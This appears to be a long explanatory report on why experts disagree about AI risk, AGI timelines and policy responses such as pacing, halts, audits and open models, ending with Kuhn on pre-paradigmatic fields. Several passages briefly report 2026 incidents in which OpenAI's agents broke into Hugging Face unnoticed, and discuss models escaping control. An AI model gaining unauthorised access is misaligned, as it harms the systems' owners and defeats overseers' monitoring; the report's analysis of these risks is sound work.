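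The lack of a reliable method for estimating the risk doesn't make the risk low. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how scientists working towards the atomic bomb in 1942 worried that an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to keep going, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article argues that people who warn about AI should show the same discipline. But if Bethe and his colleagues had been unable to do the calculation, that would not have shown that the test was safe.

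A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction is also a prediction about an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it is not evidence about how large the risk is.

Their objection is valid against how people often do use the numbers. A government that multiplied 10% by the value of every future human life would get an enormous answer based on very little evidence, and could use it to justify almost anything. The belief that the risk isn't negligible has to rest on reasons people can examine, such as that alignment is unsolved and AI systems are improving rapidly, and not on the percentages alone.

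Low estimates are also easy to misuse, because it often isn't clear what a forecaster is assuming. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low estimates aren't a reason to oppose those restrictions. An engineer may say that a flood is unlikely because she expects the council to repair a dam, but her forecast doesn't justify cancelling the repairs.

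A researcher whom Marcus quotes suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to justify a particular precaution, and only then asking whether it is that high. If a government would require outside tests of the most capable models at any risk above one in a thousand, it doesn't have to choose between the superforecasters' 2.4% and the experts' 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

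## Why do forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades?

How much experts worry about AI depends partly on how soon they expect it to become far more capable, and they disagree about that too. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050. That October, according to Playtech, 22.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI already existed.

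Some forecasters predict narrower events than AGI. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project also forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research.

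In this table, a date means that the group saw a 50% chance of the event by then, unless the row says otherwise.

| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
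| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists |

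Most groups' forecasts have moved closer. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, according to Portfolio, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 24 in seven years. On Metaculus, the median was about 50 years away in 2020, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that a group has been slow to respond to the evidence. It isn't proof, because different researchers answered each survey and some of the progress may have been a surprise.

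The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its April 2025 scenario had AI fully automating coding in 2027. By January 2026 the team expected this in the early 2030s, according to HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

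Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and in November the whole team forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The forecast date has moved by about three years twice in nineteen months, so it is a poor basis for plans that work only if it is right.

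### How much the definitions explain

The investor Nathan Benaich ended his October *State of AI Report* with the prediction "AGI 2027" and didn't define AGI. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score that prediction a year later.

The Cybernews and Forecasting Research Institute figures show how much a definition can matter. Suppose an AI system can draft a contract, interpret a scan and write a program about as well as a competent professional. A researcher could reasonably tell Cybernews that this is AGI. But the system would fall short of the institute's definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 22.3% and the experts who said 2050 could therefore both be right.

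Even forecasts on the same website can differ by years because they define general AI differently. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and a date four years later for the first general AI system.

The institute's 2050 date is also easy to misread because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Under the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches about 50% in the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

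But definitions don't explain the whole gap. The AI safety leaders' definition of AGI included physical jobs, which the institute's leaves out, and required the machines to be cheaper than people. In those respects their AGI is harder to build, yet their date is 17 years earlier. One of the leaders would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The institute's definition is harder to meet in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation and compares AI with the best tenth of workers, but that seems unlikely to account for 17 years.

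The clearest disagreement is about two very similar events. In November the AI Futures team gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The institute's experts gave about a 20% chance (a quarter of their 80%) that AGI would arrive by 2039. They answered six months earlier and might answer differently now, but their estimates would have to change a great deal to match the AI Futures team's.

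Individual experts are also less sure than a single date suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, if one expert's best guess is 2035 and another's is 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, the variance within each forecast is 100. The variance between the two guesses is also 100, because each is 10 years from their average of 2045. If each forecast follows a bell curve, the first expert sees a 16% chance of a date after 2045, and the second sees the same chance of a date before it.

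Kokotajlo was uncertain about when superintelligence would arrive. In January 2026, he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195.

### Will AI research speed itself up?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI systems would get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually AI development, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier AI companies.

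Measuring AI's research abilities doesn't settle the disagreement, because experts draw different conclusions from the same measurements. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a pilot survey asking eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions.

A simple version of the AI Futures Project's model shows how small disagreements about the present can turn into large ones about dates. It starts from how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, which the project calls uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

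months until the automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, U was 20 and d was 5. That gives about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Anthropic's employees reported a typical uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April, which would cut the wait to 13 months. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and an experiment by METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was probably too low. An uplift of 1.04 would make the wait 44 months, or more than seven years if the doubling time were also 10 months. People who accept the same formula could therefore still disagree by six years.

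After that, the date of AGI depends on how much of AI research is coding. Much of the debate is about "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. If people remain better at this, much faster coding might speed up research only modestly. If AI systems acquire research taste too, they could do all of the research, and the AI Futures team expects systems that can do all other office work to follow quickly.

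### Are present methods enough?

Many academics doubt that current methods are enough to reach AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that over three quarters of respondents to a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce it. The survey accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder, they found that AI systems struggle to plan far ahead, can't keep learning after training, don't remember particular events as people do, and reason poorly about cause and effect.

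If fixing those weaknesses requires new ideas, nobody can estimate the date by extending a trend line. But it isn't clear what counts as a new idea. Todd (2026) lists four sources of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*: training on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting models reason for longer, and better software for running them as agents. A sceptic could count the last three as the kind of new ideas he thought necessary, while an optimist could count them as current approaches that are still working.

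Researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't necessarily expect a long wait either. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Only 34% didn't, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Some of them may have been careless, but others presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

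### What could still be slow

Even very capable AI might take a long time to change the economy. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told *The Guardian* that many people had moved their forecasts later during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. HotNews reports that he also thought "enormous inertia" in the real world would delay complete social change.

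The first AI agents for shoppers are a small example. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) says OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to win users for browsers that act on their own, and an OpenAI checkout feature tested with Walmart had disappointing results. Walmart did better with an assistant inside its own app. The article also says AI made enormous leaps in research and coding, where mistakes are often easier to detect and nobody has to persuade shoppers to change their habits.

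Robots may also take longer than software. Several of the AI safety leaders said they had chosen later dates because of physical work. Physical work may also be one reason why AI Impacts' respondents gave a much later date for automating every occupation than for machines that can do every task.

These limits affect forecasts of how employers will use AI more than forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 and large effects on employment in 2045, so two people who seem to disagree about AI may just be thinking of different stages.

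### How accurate past forecasts were

Some of the shorter-term questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament have since been settled. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school pupils, by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

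The experts had assigned the outcome a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. This is some evidence that the experts understood this subject better, but it is weak because it comes from only one question.

Later forecasts were also too low. Todd, a member of the institute's expert panel, predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2026 AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. That was well above the average forecast from the experts, the superforecasters or the public, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

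The institute has itself said, in a 2026 post on the future of AI research, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Four other forecasts, with the outcomes that Todd and the institute report, show the same tendency:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
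| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd thinks his own benchmark forecasts were too low partly because he thought in terms of points gained. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects two more points a year would predict 10% after three more years, but if the score keeps doubling every year, it will reach 32%.

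Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd cautions that formal validation could take years. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the problems. Anthropic has since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, in a language that lets a computer check each step. If either result holds up, the median forecast was nearly three decades too late.

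Todd's scoring probably exaggerates the bias somewhat. AI can beat a 2030 forecast as early as 2026, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030. Questions with early answers are therefore disproportionately ones where progress was fast. This doesn't explain the misses on LiveCodeBench Pro or the Olympiad, because AI more than doubled the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast a year early, and the Olympiad question had a 2025 deadline.

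Some forecasters have also been too early. According to TechBullion, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026. In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in their scenario, though a later assessment put it at 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to eighteen months.

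Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there haven't been any. This suggests that the experts mainly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at well-defined tasks. It is much less clear that they underestimate how quickly it will replace people in ordinary jobs.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself. These results therefore can't show whose date is right, but they do justify moving the panel experts' dates slightly earlier and company leaders' dates slightly later.

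The differences between forecasts don't make every date equally plausible. Someone who concluded that forecasters know nothing might consider AGI equally likely to arrive in each of the next hundred years, which would put the probability of AGI by the end of 2050 at 24%. The institute's experts put it at about 40%, and their mistakes so far are mostly a reason to raise that estimate.

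## What do experts want done about AI risk?

AI researchers agree much more about the need for safety research than about how fast AI should advance. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research, according to Portfolio. They were split on pace, with 34% preferring faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress.

The last three figures measure researchers' views on the pace of AI progress, not their support for a policy. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which covers the previous round, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the common objection that rivals would carry on at full speed. A researcher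 could answer "slower" and still oppose a law that slowed only American companies.

In October 2026 Cybernews asked its respondents how quickly companies should develop the most advanced systems. The table compares their answers with those from the last two AI Impacts surveys.

| Survey | Slower | Current speed | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 34.7% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 34% | 29% | 34% |
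| Cybernews, October 2026 | 54.9% | 25.5% | At most 19.6% |

The 54.9% is the sum of the 39.2% who wanted companies to slow down and the 15.7% who wanted a temporary suspension, which Playtech reports separately. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) correctly reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping, but that is about 56 people, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The poll can't show whether opinion shifted after the break-ins of 2026, though it may well have, because it asked different people a different question. The best evidence of a shift comes from AI Impacts, whose share for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a little over a year, before any of those incidents.

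Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that only 5% of the foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations expect regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. More than 70% think a serious accident is most likely to trigger change. These are predictions, so they don't show what the respondents want governments to do.

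### Measures that opponents both support

Safety research is the easiest measure to support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists research topics that academics, AI developers, government representatives and civil society groups all consider important. Its steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two prominent computer scientists in China, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The organisers sent drafts to everyone at the conference and revised the text several times. People who attend a safety conference presumably favour safety research already, but AI Impacts found similar support among researchers in general.

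Critics mostly object to the choice of dangers that safety research addresses. Heidy Khlaaf objects that nobody can test the claims about extinction, and says that concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. In an article that Mediafax based on a WIRED report, she gives the example of using unreliable AI models in nuclear operations. Someone who shares her view could ask for much more safety research in a survey and then object to how the money was spent.

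*AI 2027* and its critics Kapoor and Narayanan both support outside evaluation of AI companies. Making that evaluation independent is the hard part. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November report on the speed of its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic removed evidence from the published version, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

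That is a plausible reason, and on McCandlish's account publication might even have made the race faster. But without publication, outsiders can't check the finding. Mother Jones adds that METR depends on the company's cooperation and has far less independence than a bank examiner. One solution would be for the government to employ examiners who, like bank examiners, could see everything and had a legal duty to keep it secret.

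The American government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models. According to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, developers let intelligence agencies examine their models before release. Some sceptics of AI doom oppose stricter rules because such rules could favour the technology giants over smaller competitors. An audit that costs $5 million would hardly affect Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, but a weaker reason not to audit the few companies that build frontier models.

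The need for incident reporting became obvious in 2026. Financial Express lists break-ins or unauthorised access that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September. But a duty to report would do little without better monitoring, because companies can report only what they notice. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first that OpenAI's agents had broken in. McCandlish's worry about helping competitors also applies to detailed incident reports. President Trump rejects the concern behind incident reporting, calling fears of rogue AI a hoax.

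Governments also need staff who understand frontier models. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, citing national security, and later reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Whether or not the original decision was right, somebody in government had to judge what the models could do. The usual objection is the risk of regulatory capture, where officials depend on the companies for expertise and end up serving them. Brandt and Segal say this was among their respondents' main concerns. That risk seems more a reason to hire independent experts than to leave officials without any.

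### A halt or a slower pace

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to agree on an international halt to developing superintelligence. MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW that AI companies are trying to build systems far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely". He expects a catastrophe if they succeed with present methods.

The case for a halt is strongest if the first serious AI failure would kill everyone. Engineers learned to build safe bridges partly by studying the ones that fell down, but nobody would be left to study this failure. If Scher is right about current methods, more care from companies would only delay the disaster somewhat.

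A halt would have to bind every country able to build superintelligence, and it would get harder to enforce over time. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 specialised chips today and better methods halve that number every year, it would take about 3,000 after five years, which are far easier to hide. Governments would then have to restrict research as well as chips, or keep tightening the limit on chips until it affected ordinary businesses. A halt could also last indefinitely, since its supporters and opponents would probably disagree about what counts as proof that superintelligence is safe.

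Far more people in the industry support the weaker idea of pacing, which means being able to slow frontier development on purpose. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Meta AI's chief scientist also signed.

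The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Some headlines made the statement sound like a call to slow down at once. But someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary today could sign it in case one is needed later, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories would slow down now.

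In their open letter, the lab employees wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance rapidly "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". If so, people will need to build a way to slow down before they have conclusive evidence that they need it, because building it takes time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls this the most important open letter in years and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

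Some signatories want more than the statement says. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival requires coordinating to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further than the statement. Financial Express says he warned of cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption and swarms of AI agents taking over parts of the internet, because the technology is accelerating faster than people's ability to keep it safe. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, which is understandable because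 that is the only proposal a company can carry out alone, but unlike the other two, it doesn't slow anyone down.

Critics suspect that the leading companies are calling for a slowdown to preserve their lead. Financial Express reports this suspicion among venture capitalists and in Beijing, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* says that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". A lawsuit in California accuses the companies of breaking competition law and harming paying subscribers by agreeing to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who did not sign the statement but thinks a slowdown may be needed, says that it must not look like regulatory capture or collusion.

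These suspicions are reasonable, because a limit on new models does protect whoever has the best existing ones, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. A government could deal with part of the problem by setting the limits itself and giving outsiders access to the safety evidence, instead of letting the companies agree on limits in private.

### Safeguards, open models and resilience

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants companies to keep developing AI quickly and make it safe as they go. He treats AI failures as a manageable engineering problem. Many technologies did become safer this way, as engineers found faults in use and fixed them. Delay would also postpone AI's benefits along with its risks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its testing while it better isolated its test environments, which is roughly how Huang's approach should work.

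His approach depends on safeguards improving at least as fast as the systems they contain. Pachocki doubts they will. He wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (reported in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He runs research at a company that profits from moving fast, so his warning is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding. But "much longer" leaves a lot of room for disagreement about when to slow down.

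Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg worry more about control of AI becoming concentrated than about humans losing control of it. According to TVW, LeCun has argued that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will mediate all the information people receive. Zuckerberg argued in an August manifesto that other concerns about AI are overstated and that the greater danger is control by a single organisation or government.

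If three companies controlled every capable AI system, they could decide which political questions those systems would answer. One remedy is for developers to release open-weight models, which means publishing the numbers a model learned in training so that anyone can run or modify it. A newspaper, university or small country could then run its own model without anyone's permission.

The main objection to releasing open models is that developers can't take them back. If researchers discover six months later that a model helps people make a biological weapon, the company can stop offering it but can't delete the copies people have downloaded. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9% of the researchers considered misuse the biggest risk of the next ten years, compared with 28.2% for structural effects such as concentrated power and 20.4% for misaligned AI.

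Open release may also spread power less than its supporters hope, because running a very large model for millions of people still takes a data centre. Its supporters have interests too, since Meta's strategy has relied on open models. But the two sides sometimes disagree less than they seem to. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", although it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model.

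Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience, or making society harder to damage. For example, a hospital that repairs its software and keeps offline copies of its records is safer from human hackers, criminals who use AI, and AI agents that nobody told to attack it. The hospital doesn't have to predict which of them will attack, and its precautions work even if China never signs a treaty. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they also argue that trying to stop the spread of AI would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

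Strengthening society's defences is probably the least controversial of the disputed remedies, and experts mainly disagree about whether it is enough. Kapoor himself thinks AI could give attackers a temporary advantage in the next few years because defenders need time to adapt, according to Mediafax. Altman says pacing may be necessary for the same reason, to give society time to "harden". Some defences also take much longer to put in place than others. A company can repair software in a day, but a new vaccine takes months at best to make and distribute. It is also unclear whether any amount of preparation would protect people from a system much smarter than they are.

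### Four questions behind the dispute

How much people want to slow AI development depends partly on how much harm they think a delay would do. If AI is about to produce cures for common diseases, a two-year delay would mean the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived. But slowing frontier development wouldn't take away existing models, which hospitals and laboratories have barely learned to use. An economist will think a delay does less harm if they expect most of the benefits to come from these models rather than from the next few generations. Unless people used the delay to improve alignment or defences, it would only postpone the same risk.

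A second question is whether rivals would comply. The Axios headline calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose a company scores each outcome for itself as follows, where a higher number is better:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gets one more point by racing. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. A treaty with inspections can change this. If each company knew it would be fined two points for racing, it would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

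The company's choice also depends on its beliefs about alignment. The score of 4 assumes that the winner keeps control of what it builds. If a company thought it would probably lose control, winning might be worth only 2, which is worse than the 3 it gets when both slow down. It would then want to slow down as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. People who think alignment is very hard therefore have some reason to think coordination is easier than it looks, provided they can convince their rivals that it is hard.

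Current evidence on compliance is discouraging. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic bombs. President Trump is unwilling to slow American AI because he thinks China would get ahead. The foreign policy experts consider a US–China agreement the most likely way to get binding rules, but Brandt and Segal call it a dim prospect. Companies did comply when the US government blocked their new models, so a slowdown within one country looks more feasible.

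Researchers also disagree about whether safety research needs the newest models. Some failures appear only in more capable systems. Researchers could not have used a 2022 chatbot to study how hundreds of agents coordinate an attack, for example. Better models can also help with the research itself. But nobody has solved alignment for existing systems, so safety researchers would have plenty to do if development stopped tomorrow. Both points may be right. If so, the best time to slow down would be when models are good enough to help safety researchers but not yet capable enough to escape their control, though it is unclear whether anyone would recognise that time when it came.

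Finally, people disagree about whether concentrated power is a greater danger than AI itself. Some people who don't dismiss extinction also worry about concentrated power. Field and colleagues found that their 25 interviewees most often raised concerns about concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view, even though 20 of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

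Yet people who share this worry propose different remedies. LeCun takes it as a reason to spread AI more widely. Bengio calls both the US–China race and the competition between companies a fight for domination, and concludes that development of the most advanced systems should slow down. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem. For instance, an international body with the power to inspect every data centre would itself be a large concentration of power. People who disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI are unlikely to agree on which danger is greater, since the answer depends partly on that likelihood.

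### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about values and would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose two researchers agree that a two-year pause would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and delay a cancer treatment by two years. One might support the pause because she thinks it's wrong to risk people's lives without their consent, while the other might oppose it because he thinks people who are already ill have the stronger claim.

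The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI (*AI and the Future of National Security*). The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, reports that for 61% of respondents, the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed their own threshold for continuing to seek American leadership in AI.

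Two officials who both estimate a 5% risk from AI could still disagree about whether their country should keep trying to lead in AI. One who would accept a 10% risk for national leadership would continue, while one who would accept only 2% would not. Their estimate is a factual claim that could be wrong, and evidence about AI could change it. But evidence alone couldn't settle how much risk national leadership is worth, because that is a judgement about what matters more.

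You can often tell whether people disagree about facts or values by asking what would change their minds. If an opponent of pacing would support it once inspectors could prove that China was complying, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If he would still oppose it because he thinks governments have no right to restrict research, the dispute is about values.

Even the factual questions go well beyond AI. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether safety research needs newer models, but a diplomat can better judge whether China would keep to an agreement, and an economist or a doctor knows more about what people would lose from a delay. To answer the AI Impacts survey's question about pace, researchers had to combine their knowledge of AI with guesses about these other subjects and their own hopes for humanity, which makes their even split less surprising.

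The public has as much right as the researchers to an opinion on the values involved. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite, according to The Straits Times. The poll also found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The answers about safety and competition are useful evidence of what Americans want a government to protect. Support for a slowdown is a less reliable guide to policy, because whether a slowdown would make people safer is a factual question that most respondents had no special knowledge of.

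## How much can a field know before it has a shared theory?

AI safety researchers sometimes describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they do not yet share a theory, methods and standards for judging results. Researchers can still learn useful things in such a field. People in similarly unsettled fields worked out how to protect buildings from lightning and how to cure scurvy.

### Electricity before Franklin

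The idea of a pre-paradigmatic field comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes a paradigm as an achievement that wins over most researchers in a field and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* did this for the study of light. Before Newton, some writers thought light was particles given off by objects, while others thought it was a change in whatever lay between the object and the eye. Each writer had to build the subject from its foundations, picked the observations that suited him, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to describe nature.

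Kuhn's main example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some experimenters took attraction as the basic effect, explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce, and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, but they couldn't explain conduction any better. Those who started from conduction thought of electricity as a fluid running through materials, and then had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

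They also had no agreed way to tell which facts mattered. If you hold a rubbed glass rod near some chaff, the chaff jumps to the rod and then bounces off. The bounce is an important clue, because it happens when the chaff has picked up charge from the rod and the two repel each other. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention it, because it looked like an ordinary mechanical rebound.

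Kuhn says that the members of such fields were scientists, even if the overall result was "something less than science", and that they could still make significant discoveries and inventions. A paradigm did not require complete agreement either. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity won over most researchers in the mid-eighteenth century, although it never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of Franklin's one. Researchers argued about this for years, but they soon realised that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, so both sides continued their work.

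Margaret Masterman, who worked in computer science at Cambridge, thought Kuhn had confused fields that have no paradigm with fields that have several. She made the distinction in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. In a field with no paradigm, people collect facts casually, argue about philosophy and make no progress. In a field with several, each group has a technique that works on its own part of the subject, and some of these techniques become quite advanced. But the groups define their terms in conflicting ways, and no technique covers the whole subject. Researchers in such a field may know a great deal, but their knowledge doesn't form a single account of the subject. Masterman put the psychology, social science and information science of her day in this category.

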